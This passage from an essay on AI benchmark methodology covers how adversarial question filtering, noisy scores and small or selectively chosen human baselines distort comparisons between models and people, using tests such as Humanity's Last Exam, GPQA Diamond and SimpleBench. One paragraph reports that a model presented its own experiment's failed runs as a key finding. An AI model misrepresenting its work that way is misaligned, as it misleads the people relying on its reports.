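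*a benchmark is a sensor* attributes this trade-off to the mix of questions. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive within a narrow range of ability. Widely varied difficulty covers a wider range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier. The slope therefore doesn't fully measure discriminative power. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's noise separately from its slope, and a steep but noisy benchmark may separate two models less reliably than one with a lower slope and less noise.

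The estimates are also least certain for the newest tests. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests, because most models still score close to zero on them.

A single capability number also leaves out each model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. More recently, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 164 to 167 on software engineering.

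### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

Epoch AI also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November 2026, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

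In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of the previous month's round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the grading criteria. Some criteria are much easier to meet than others, and work that meets 65% of them still has to be rejected or revised. The standard for a human employee is 100% by definition, so the human gap here is how far the work falls short of an employer's requirements, not of the measured scores of a group of people.

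The 17-point lead could partly be luck. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round was about the same size, one task on which Fable won by 60 points would contribute more than 5 of the 17. The lead would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the difference between the two models across tasks was below about 25 points, which is far from certain for such varied work. Each task has many grading criteria, but these aren't independent evidence, because one early mistake can cause a model to fail several of them.

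Another possibility is that Fable is the better model and the index fails to show it, perhaps because many of the index's benchmarks are close to their ceilings. In that case, Fable should also lead on other tests of realistic work. But it does not lead on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they consider that model poor at software engineering.

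The most likely explanation is that Epoch's tasks require a different mix of skills and that the size of the gap is uncertain. In the October round, models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small an output limit, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Few automatically graded benchmarks would catch a mistake like that. A research organisation choosing between the two models has good reason to try both on its own tasks, where the difference is unlikely to be exactly 17 points.

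### Do tests of the same ability rank models alike?

If a new test measures the same ability as an old one, the two should rank models in a similar order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked how far this holds across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias, and compared the rankings within and between groups. They left out four benchmarks that barely separated the best model from the middle one and four with formatting problems.

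The capability tests mostly produced similar rankings of the models, even when they were labelled as testing different abilities. The rankings from a reasoning test and a knowledge test were typically about as similar as those from two reasoning tests. Summarisation was the only exception.

One likely reason is that the models varied widely in size, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters where known. A very large model will usually beat a very small one at both knowledge and reasoning, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. Their result is compatible with the disagreement over Fable and Astra, because when two models have nearly equal general ability, their particular strengths can determine which ranks higher.

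A similar ranking is weak evidence that a new test measures the same thing as the old one. All five models in the MMLU comparison keep their order on MMLU-Pro, but a test of a quite different ability might have ranked them the same way.

Model rankings agreed much less across safety tests, even those with the same label. One safety test, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Its questions often lack the information needed to answer them, so a model can fail by reasoning badly or by relying on a stereotype.

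Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format also predicted similar rankings, about twice as strongly as sharing a label did. Tests graded by a language model differed most clearly from the rest. A replacement test that switches from multiple choice to written answers graded by a model may reorder the models even if it covers the same subject. The scoring method may also affect the gap between Fable and Astra, because Epoch's staff graded that work by hand, while the index relies mostly on automatically scored benchmarks.

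## Experiments on keeping only the questions that models fail

MMLU-Pro dropped thousands of questions that were easy for small models, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard rewrote its tasks until they were hard for two Gemini models. Both used a mild form of adversarial filtering, which means building a test by removing the items that chosen models answer correctly. Filtering reliably lowers scores, and it makes the gap to human scores harder to interpret because part of that gap may come from the choice of questions.

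### How the filtering works

The simplest version runs one or more models on a pool of candidate questions and discards the ones they get right. AFLite, a more elaborate algorithm, judges how easy a question is from the model's internal representation of it. In the form used by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, it has four steps:

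1. Partly train the filtering model on a small share of the training questions, then use it to turn every question into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on those numbers, each on a different random subset of the training questions.
3. Remove every test question that a large enough share of the classifiers answers correctly, along with the easiest training questions.
4. Repeat with the remaining questions until a round removes very few.

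Other test makers ask people to write questions that a model will get wrong. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Its paid writers learned immediately whether a model had answered their example correctly, and had an incentive to find examples that it failed. *GRACE* (2025) uses a similar method for quiz questions whose clues get gradually easier. Its writers see which sentences make a question harder for models, and they revise the question until models struggle but people can still answer. Expert editors then check that the question is clear, since a wrong answer to a vague question is poor evidence of a weakness in the model.

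Repeated revision also makes it more likely that a model will fail some version of a question by chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any version correctly. A writer who tries five versions has a 67% chance of seeing at least one failure, even if the last version is no harder than the first. Requiring several models to fail the same version is a good safeguard. If four models each had an independent 80% chance of answering correctly, all four would fail a given version only 0.16% of the time.

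### Equal ability and a gap of 100 points

Suppose a model and a group of people both answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model misses 200 questions, and the people get about 160 of those right. A test maker who keeps only these 160 will record 0% for the model and 100% for the people, even though they scored the same on the full set.

Later scores on those questions depend on why the model missed them. It may have had an 80% chance of answering each question in the test correctly and been unlucky on these, or it may be a model that would miss the same questions every time. The table applies the same two assumptions to the people.

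| Who takes the 160 questions | Score if misses were chance | Score if misses were stable |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 80% | 0% |
| The same people again | 80% | 100% |
| An equally good model with different weaknesses | 80% | 80% |
| Equally good people with different weaknesses | 80% | 80% |

If the model missed the questions by chance, the gap disappears when it takes the test again. If it misses the same questions each time, the gap remains for that model, but a different model scores only 20 points below the original people. That smaller gap also comes from selection, because the test maker kept only questions that these people had answered correctly. A new group of people would score the same as the new model.

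Real models fall between the two extremes. If a model scores *s* on the full pool, its expected score when it retakes the questions it missed is

second score = *s*(1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts at the same question. It is 0 for pure chance and 1 for completely stable misses. With *s* at 80% and *ρ* at 0.5, the model would get 40% of those questions right the second time.

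The same procedure can produce a gap in the other direction. Keeping only the questions that the model got right and the people missed would also leave about 160, and the model would lead by 100 points. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of how people and AI systems answer questions together, includes some questions that favour the AI and some that favour people in order to test whether people know when to rely on the AI.

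### Eighteen filters on the same four datasets

Phang and colleagues tested the effect of filtering by changing only the model used to filter. They used 18 models from the BERT and RoBERTa generation and four datasets. MNLI and SNLI contain the same kind of problem as ANLI, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Each model filtered each dataset, and the researchers then tested all 18 models on every filtered version. They averaged over repeated training and filtering runs so that a single lucky run would have little effect.

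Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

The filtered MNLI was much harder, but it did not separate the models better. Scores ranged from 60.2% to 90.8% on the full test, but were all between about 35% and 45% on the hardest filtered version. When scores are that close, a few more right answers can move a model several places. The order of the models changed from one filter to the next, and the strongest filters distorted it badly on MNLI and SNLI.

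Models had not yet scored as close to the maximum on the other two datasets, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, and most still scored well above chance even after the strongest filter. Stronger models tended to stay ahead of weaker ones, although the exact order still depended on the filter.

Filtering hurt the filtering model most. A model usually fell several places in the ranking on the version it had filtered itself, and no model rose. The weakest models fell less because they had little room to fall. The researchers trained the copy that took the test separately from the copy that did the filtering, so the two shared only their original pretraining. This shared pretraining was enough to give them many of the same weaknesses, as in the stable column of the table above.

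Stronger filters also kept more questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and the datasets included only those on which at least three agreed. Agreement was high on the questions removed in the first round of filtering and lower on those that remained. The remaining questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. In any of these cases, people would probably do worse on them than on the full test. Comparing a model's score on the filtered questions with a human baseline from the full test would therefore exaggerate how far the model trails people.

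The results on questions written to fool a model were similar but weaker. Phang and colleagues trained their models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. Most models scored at chance in the later rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. Random guessing would have done better, so a lack of ability can't fully explain its score. The writers had found questions that it reliably answered wrong. This is weak evidence about the method in general, though, because ANLI's writers had targeted only two of the 18 models.

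### The case the researchers make for filtering

Phang and colleagues still think the method can work. As intended, filtering made the questions harder for nearly all models, not only for the one that filtered them. They also expect some instability in the rankings, because a test with more very hard questions will leave more models close to guessing. They consider it inadequate to score questions on which people disagree against a single majority answer, but such questions can be useful if the score rewards a model for predicting how people's answers are divided.

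They advise test makers to try a wide range of models, and not to judge a filtered test's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it. Filtering with several different models might spread the penalty more evenly, but it would cost more and would still favour questions on which people disagree.

More recent checks on current models give mixed results. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, used models from five companies to choose its grammar questions. The paper then rescored each company's models on questions chosen without using that company's models. OpenAI's scores fell by 0.014 and Google's rose by 0.022, both less than the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04 for a single model. But Meta's rose by 0.12, and DeepSeek's and xAI's by 0.07 each. The effect remained when the paper excluded the models used for filtering, so it also applied to other models from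 the same companies.

This tests family bias better than a leaderboard can, because it estimates how a company's models would have scored under a different filter. The penalty was negligible for two leading companies and large for Meta, and no one could have predicted from the filter's design which companies it would hurt. One grammar test can't establish how large the effect is in mathematics or programming.

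### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam strictly filtered its questions against the frontier models of its time. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes a public set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. A $500,000 prize fund rewarded the best questions.

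Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. These were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images, according to the exam's original paper. Every model had to get a written-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and expert reviewers then narrowed these to the final set.

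| Model | Helped to filter the questions? | Launch score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text-only questions) | No | 13.4% |

The four filtering models were retaking questions that they had nearly all failed before. The organisers attribute the models' few correct answers to inconsistency between runs and to guessing on multiple-choice questions. Scores this low on a second attempt mean that the models failed most of the same questions again. Models not used in the filtering also did badly, so most of the weaknesses were common to models of that generation. o3-mini may have scored higher partly because the questions weren't selected for its failures, but it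 was also a newer model and took only the text questions.

The *Nature* paper infers from the low scores that there is "a marked gap" between the models and the expert human frontier on academic questions with definite answers. It also says that the scores are low "partially by design" and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. It says a high score would show expert-level performance on such questions, but not an ability to do research independently.

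The human side of this gap is a different expert for each question, the contributor who wrote it and already knew the answer. The selection is therefore close to the one in the thought experiment, where the test maker kept only questions that the model missed and people got right. Few experts could answer much of an exam that ranges from category theory to hummingbird tendons. The launch scores are good evidence that the models lacked a great deal of knowledge that some specialist has, but they are not evidence that a typical professor would have outscored o1 on the whole exam.

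The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 official answers are wrong, and a model answers 80% of the other 980 questions correctly. If it matches none of the 20 wrong answers, it will appear to fail 216 questions. Keeping only those raises the share with wrong official answers from 2% to more than 9%. Expert review can remove some of these questions, but the organisers estimate that experts still disagree with about 15% of the exam's public answers.

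### Looser filters in 2026

Three benchmarks also used models to choose difficult questions, but none required every model to fail. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions from 49 mathematicians. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) tested whether models can recognise the same building in photographs, floor plans and other drawings. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) had models do the monthly bookkeeping of invented companies.

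| Benchmark | Rule for keeping questions | Best score of a filtering model | Best score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Every model fails (one may pass on multiple choice) | 8.0% | 13.4% |
| Leipzig | At most three of five models succeed | 44% | 44% |
| ARCH-B | At most two of four models succeed | 78.0% | 83.9% |
| APEX-Accounting | The ten companies with the lowest average scores from three models | 48.0% | 56.4% |

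The Leipzig scores in the table come from the first round in May 2026, in which the models that filtered the questions each had one attempt. Three of them then had 20 more attempts at every question, which helps show whether their misses were stable. GPT-5.5 rose from 44% to an average of 52%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15% to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 13% to 15%. We would expect a rise if the rule had favoured questions that the models had missed by chance, but an outside company ran the later attempts, and different settings may explain part of it.

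Even so, most of GPT-5.5's misses were stable. The published counts of how often it solved each question imply that if it retook only the questions it had missed on one run, it would get about one in six right, compared with about half if its misses had been pure chance. Some of those misses were failures to finish, since 31% of its runs produced no answer.

A question that one model consistently fails can be easy for the next. After the first round, 41 of the 100 questions remained unsolved by any of the ten models tested, which included older versions. Repeated attempts by three of those models reduced the number of unsolved questions to 16. Two models that spend much longer reasoning reduced it to 2, and newer models in September reduced it to 1. The best score on a single attempt rose from 44 to 91, although the newer models could search the web and run code, and the questions had been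 public since June.

The benchmark had also stopped separating the leaders by then. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro both solved 91 questions, and each solved four that the other missed. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercise-style questions based on published research have reached their limit for the best models but remain informative for others.

On ARCH-B, the filter did surprisingly little harm to GPT-4.1, which ranks fourth of 25 models even though it helped choose the questions. This is probably because the rule was loose. On 244 of the 354 questions, two of the four filtering models had answered correctly. Many of those correct answers probably came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Pixtral Large, another of the four, scored only 33% on the final test.

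Chance played a part here too. During filtering, the four models gave 565 right answers to the 354 questions that were kept. In the final evaluation, just three of the four gave 645. Changes to the prompt or image format may explain some of the increase, but it is hard to explain if all of the original misses were stable.

Parikh and García del Castillo y López checked whether the questions were also hard for models that had not been used to filter them. These models correctly answered 29% of the questions that all four filter models had missed, 41% of those that one had answered correctly, and 59% of those that two had. So the difficulty was largely shared between the two groups of models. This doesn't rule out an extra penalty for the filter models. Ruling that out would require a second version of the test, filtered by other models, as in *M-GATE*.

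On ARCH-B, non-experts averaged 35%, far below the best model's 84%, even though the questions had been filtered against models. Human scores were not used to choose the questions, although two researchers had to agree that each one was solvable. The participants were paid per session, whatever their score. Many were probably unfamiliar with architectural drawings, so architects might do much better.

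### Room to measure progress

APEX-Accounting is the best example here of filtering that separates models. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 tasks, but frontier models scored consistently well on them, which left little room to separate the models. The researchers took each company's 16 hardest tasks and kept the ten companies with the lowest average scores. On the resulting 160 tasks, nine models scored between 24.4% and 56.4%, and 34 of the 36 pairs of models differed significantly.

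Its rule gave partial credit and didn't require any model to fail completely. This matters because a question that every filtering model misses doesn't separate them any better than one they all solve. A rule that keeps only questions they all miss, like the one Humanity's Last Exam used for written answers, discards every question that separated them, so any differences between them on the final test must come from new attempts. The rules for ARCH-B and Leipzig keep many questions that some models solve and others miss.

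A strict filter can still be useful later, once better models begin to solve the questions. In Akhtar and colleagues' later survey, Humanity's Last Exam separated its top five models better than their other worked examples. HellaSwag also used adversarial filtering, and two years after its release, Vania and colleagues found that it was still among the datasets with the most headroom.

Whether a benchmark should keep only hard questions depends on its purpose. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes two models that perform alike on easy questions but differ on hard ones. A benchmark made mostly of easy questions will show a near-tie, which would mislead a user whose work is hard. By the same reasoning, a filtered benchmark will exaggerate the difference for a user whose work is mostly routine. The paper reports that mismatches of this kind are common across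 the 25 popular benchmarks studied.

Rankings on a filtered test also need some caution. Benchek and colleagues warn that filtering may have lowered the scores of the three models they used as filters (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and of other models from the same companies. They doubt that this explains the ranking, because Claude Fable 5 came first and GPT-5.6 Sol third even though older models from their families helped to filter the questions. That is reasonable evidence against a large penalty for a whole family, but not against one of a few points. Fable leads Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 by 3.8 points, and no Meta model helped to filter, so a family penalty would mean that Fable's true lead is larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro's eighth place is harder to interpret because it was itself one of the filters.

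### How much of the gap selection creates

A filtered test can reveal a real weakness, and the evidence is strongest when the questions were chosen without using the models or people being compared. ARCH-B's tests of other models and Grok 2's launch score on Humanity's Last Exam meet this condition for models, and APEX-Accounting comes close to meeting it for people. After the filtering, independent accountants solved 20 of the APEX-Accounting tasks from scratch, and their answers agreed with the official solutions on 273 of 276 grading criteria (about 99%). Their answers had not been used to pick the tasks, so their success doesn't result from selection in the way a question writer's does.

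Claude Fable 5, the best model, met 56.4% of the criteria across all 160 tasks, roughly 42 points less than the accountants. The accountants solved only a small sample, but they would have been well ahead even with a much lower score, so the gap on these tasks is very probably real. It can't be generalized to bookkeeping as a whole, because Benchek and colleagues chose these tasks for being hard for models. The gap must have been smaller on the original pool of 599, where frontier models scored consistently high. Publishing both groups' scores on the whole pool would show how much smaller. Other makers of filtered tests could do the same with little extra work, since they have already run the filtering models on every candidate question.

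## Studies that measure people on the same questions

Professional accountants solved the APEX-Accounting tasks. Accounting students with one afternoon and no pay would probably have met fewer of the criteria, which would have made the gap between human and model scores smaller even with the same model. For every human baseline, researchers choose whom to recruit, how much time to give them and whether to pay them, and these choices vary widely between studies.

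### The choices behind a human score

A benchmark's human score can depend heavily on who takes the test. GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. A model that scores 50% is 15 points behind the first group and 16 points ahead of the second.

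Human scores also depend on effort, which is hard to observe. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) gave questionnaires to 87 unpaid volunteers, who typically took about 15 minutes. The expected baseline was around 90%, but the volunteers averaged 70.1%. Boredom may explain part of the shortfall, but the volunteers' wrong answers were often the same as the models', which suggests that some questions were harder than they looked.

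Studies also differ in their tools, instructions and number of questions. *LongReasonArena* (2025) let seven computer science students search for solutions and use computational tools, but asked them not to run code that solved a whole problem. They averaged 75% on 20 questions from one difficulty level. If the students gave 20 answers in total, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 53% to 89%.

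After everyone has answered, the researchers still have to turn the answers into one number. Suppose five people take a five-question test, with each right answer scored 1 and each wrong answer scored 0.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Cem | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Dee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
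| Eve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A model that scores 80% beats the average person by 20 points, ties with the best person, and trails the majority vote by 20 points.

Majority voting can raise or lower people's scores. If each person has an independent 60% chance of solving a question, a majority of five gets it right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, as it might be on a good trick question, the majority gets it right only 32% of the time. Luck can also inflate the best person's score, as it can the top score on a leaderboard. On a test this short, the best score among five equally able people, each with a 60% chance on every question, would average 84%.

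The group's average score is the natural baseline for judging whether a model does better than a typical member. The group's majority vote is a fairer comparison for a model that also gets several attempts and submits its most common answer.

### "Superhuman" scores in language understanding

SuperGLUE is a set of ten natural language understanding (NLU) tasks on which models overtook people years ago, at least by the published scores. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from. On six of the tasks, at least one of the five leading systems beat the human baseline.

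| Task | People | Best system | Questions people answered | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading) | 81.8 | 89.6 | all 166 | not declared |
| ReCoRD (reading) | 91.7 | 96.4 | all 10,000 | $3.60 |
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 | $17 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading) | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 |
| CommitmentBank (does a statement follow?) | 95.8 | 98.6 | 100 of 250 | $23.75 |
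| AX-g (pronouns and gender) | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100 of 356 | $23.75 |

The systems' lead on BoolQ is only about 1.1 standard errors, because the human score comes from 100 questions. The lead on RTE is about 2.1 standard errors, but that is for the best of five systems, which may have come first partly by chance. The systems' leads are largest on MultiRC and ReCoRD, where people answered every question, but these two tasks also had undeclared or very low pay. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay explains part of those leads, but they can't prove it without testing a second group that is paid properly.

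Some of SuperGLUE's choices favoured people. For six of its ten tasks, SuperGLUE used only workers who had scored at or above the median in a training round, and then took a majority vote of five. Another task, WiC, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its human score is an average of individual scores, and people still lead by 80.0 to 77.7.

A human score can also be low because people disagree with the official answers. Declerck and colleagues describe an experiment in which 25 people at a Danish language technology conference judged six examples from WiC. The majority disagreed with the official answer on three of them. In one, the official answer is that "fall" has the same sense in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. Six examples are too few to show how common such cases are.

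*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale. Across nine tasks about social and everyday judgement, people's agreement with the official answers ranged from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on social support, which is no better than guessing. On irony, people agreed 73% of the time, so a model that matched the official labels 85% of the time would seem to beat them by 12 points, but it might only have learned how the original labellers thought.

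The human score on SQuAD1.1, a reading test, measures how closely people agree on which words answer a question. At least three people highlighted the answer to each question in a passage. One person's choice served as the human attempt, and the others' choices served as the answer key. Under exact-match scoring, someone who highlighted "in 1990" when the others chose "1990" would be marked wrong. The best system scored 8.3 points higher than people on exact match, and part of that lead may come from learning which words people usually highlight.

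The bias can also favor people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* re-examines a language test and argues that the original comparison overestimated people and underestimated models. In its data, people and the weaker models both struggled with questions that invite a reasonable inference beyond what the sentence literally says.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence either that the language models of the time were superhuman or that people were still better. That seems right for most of SuperGLUE. They also cite a study of an earlier benchmark, GLUE, in which the gap between people and systems widened by more than 3 points on average when researchers kept only the questions that five annotators had answered unanimously. They take this as a sign that unclear questions had lowered people's scores. That may be part of the reason, but keeping only the questions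 that people agree on would raise people's scores anyway, just as keeping only the questions that models fail would lower models' scores.

### GPQA Diamond and selection on human success

The GPQA Diamond questions were openly chosen based on how people answered them. Two experts in the field and several skilled non-experts tried each GPQA question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, the Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

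GPQA Diamond is hard for non-experts, but its selection rule should make it easier for experts than the full set, even though people often call it the hardest part of GPQA. The two experts' own answers also can't provide a fair baseline, because the rule selects questions they answered correctly.

A new expert's score on the questions that the first two experts both answered correctly would depend on why those two succeeded. If every expert had an independent 65% chance of answering each question correctly, the first two would both be right on about 42% of the 448 questions, or 189, and a new expert would score 65% on those. If success depended only on the question, a new expert would correctly answer nearly all the questions that the first two both got right.

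OpenAI ran the missing test when it launched its o1 model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* explains that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. The new experts therefore did only slightly better on Diamond than the original experts did on the full set. This suggests that luck played a large part in selecting the Diamond questions, although OpenAI's experts may have worked less hard or had specialities further from the questions. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD.

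Several figures for expert accuracy on GPQA are now in use. Experts scored 65% on the full set, or 74% after allowing for errors they identified in retrospect. OpenAI has since quoted 70% as the expert baseline when comparing GPT-4's 39% with GPT-5.2's 92%. GPT-4 is below all three figures and GPT-5.2 is above them, but a model at 72% would beat the experts only if the baseline were 65% or 70%.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) later had 20 validators, 17 with PhDs, review worked solutions to the Diamond questions. It marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because its validators disagreed with the question writers. For several of these, an original validator had already expressed doubt. Two experts giving the official answer is good evidence that it is right but doesn't prove it.

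Without those seven questions, 191 remain, or 96.5% of the test. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45% in September 2026, or 189 correct answers, with the next two models less than a point behind. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The best models score about 25 points above OpenAI's experts, but this large negative gap does not help in choosing between them.

### The 90% attributed to experts on Humanity's Last Exam

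Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score around 90% on Humanity's Last Exam questions in their own fields. That would put them about 42 points ahead of the best model of February 2026, which scored 48.4%.

The exam's organisers don't report measuring people on its questions. The original paper refers to an expert human frontier but gives no human score, and a leaderboard run by the company Steel lists the human score as not available.

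IntuitionLabs' *AI Benchmark Explained* says that specialists reach around 90% "on the same questions", a stronger claim than Live Science's, and derives a gap of 60 to 80 points from it. It credits two other websites, Jarxiv and Galileo, neither of which created the exam. Another IntuitionLabs article acknowledges that the study does not give a directly measured overall human score. This is a guess, but the figure may come from MMLU, whose creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

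The 90% figure also fits badly with the exam's error estimate. If experts disagree with about 15% of the public answers, a specialist who always gave the answer that other experts consider right would score only about 85%. A real baseline would require new specialists in more than a hundred subjects to answer questions they hadn't written. Until someone runs that study, charts shouldn't show 90% beside the models' scores.

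### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench has a measured human baseline, but the sample is small and much depends on it. Its creator, Philip of the YouTube channel AI Explained, wanted questions that are easy for ordinary people but hard for models. In one example, a man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and counts the vegetables still on it. The answer is zero, but early models tended to focus on whether a tomato is a fruit.

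According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the current format has 213 six-option questions covering space, time, social situations and trick wording. Each model's score is its average over five runs. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, well below the 16.7% that random guessing would average. We would expect this if the wrong options are tempting.

SimpleBench's human baseline has changed more than once. In Freethink's *No, LLMs still can't reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*, Philip gave an average of 92% for a handful of people who took the full test, and acknowledged that they were more motivated and curious than most. An early version of the website, *Simple Bench*, claimed that English speakers can score over 90%. The current figure, in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, is 83.7%, from nine people.

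Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a software company's summary of the benchmark, adds that the nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and that each answered 25 random questions. Together they covered the whole test. That makes about 225 answers to 213 questions, so almost every question had just one human answer. (No whole number of right answers out of 225 gives 83.7%, so the real total was probably slightly different.)

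If all 225 answers were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) = 0.025, or 2.5 points,

and the 95% interval would run from about 79% to 89%. But this treats the nine people as equally able, which they surely weren't. Suppose that the true abilities of such people have a standard deviation of 10 points. Adding the luck involved in answering only 25 questions, their individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 12.3 points, and the average of nine scores would have a standard error of 12.3 / √9 = 4.1 points. With so few people, the interval also has to extend 2.31 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. It then runs from about 74% to 93%.

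Even that accounts only for the chance involved in drawing nine people from a pool of similar people. It doesn't make those nine representative of adults in general.

The table follows the best-known scores against both human averages.

| Model | Score | Human gap with 83.7% | Human gap with 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 27.5 | 56.2 | 64.5 |
| o1-preview | 41.7 | 42.0 | 50.3 |
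| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) | 62.4 | 21.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4 | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.6 | 4.1 | 12.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9 | 1.8 | 10.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 | −2.9 | 5.4 |

The first five scores are on SimpleBench's leaderboard, except Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which is in Doroshenko's newsletter. The newsletter also recorded Claude Fable taking the lead. The 86.6% for Fable 5.1 is less certain because it comes from Tabbit, which copied it from the leaderboard on 8 September 2026 and could not recheck it later. SimpleBench's introduction still lists Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, but that isn't strong evidence against the higher score because the introduction has been out of date before. In late 2025 it still described 13 tested models, including o1-preview, when the leaderboard below it had 51 entries.

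If 86.6% is right, Fable 5.1 scored higher than the nine people but lower than the earlier handful. The two groups may not have seen identical questions, since the test was still unfinished when Philip gave the 92% figure. Still, using a different group of people changed the gap between human and model scores by 8.3 points, more than the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The baseline therefore doesn't show whether people outperform every model or a model has overtaken them. Both Fable models probably score near the average for people like these nine.

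Models and people also get different instructions. The standard prompt for models includes "always pick the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint on a test full of trick questions. A fair comparison would give people the same hint.

SimpleBench separated some models well while the gap to human scores was still wide. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the next model by 14 points, which is more than three standard errors by the unpaired formula. The four models behind it, however, were within 2.4 points of each other. In Tabbit's record from September 2026, the five highest model scores range from 81.9% to 86.6%, a spread of about 1.3 standard errors.

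### What a report should disclose

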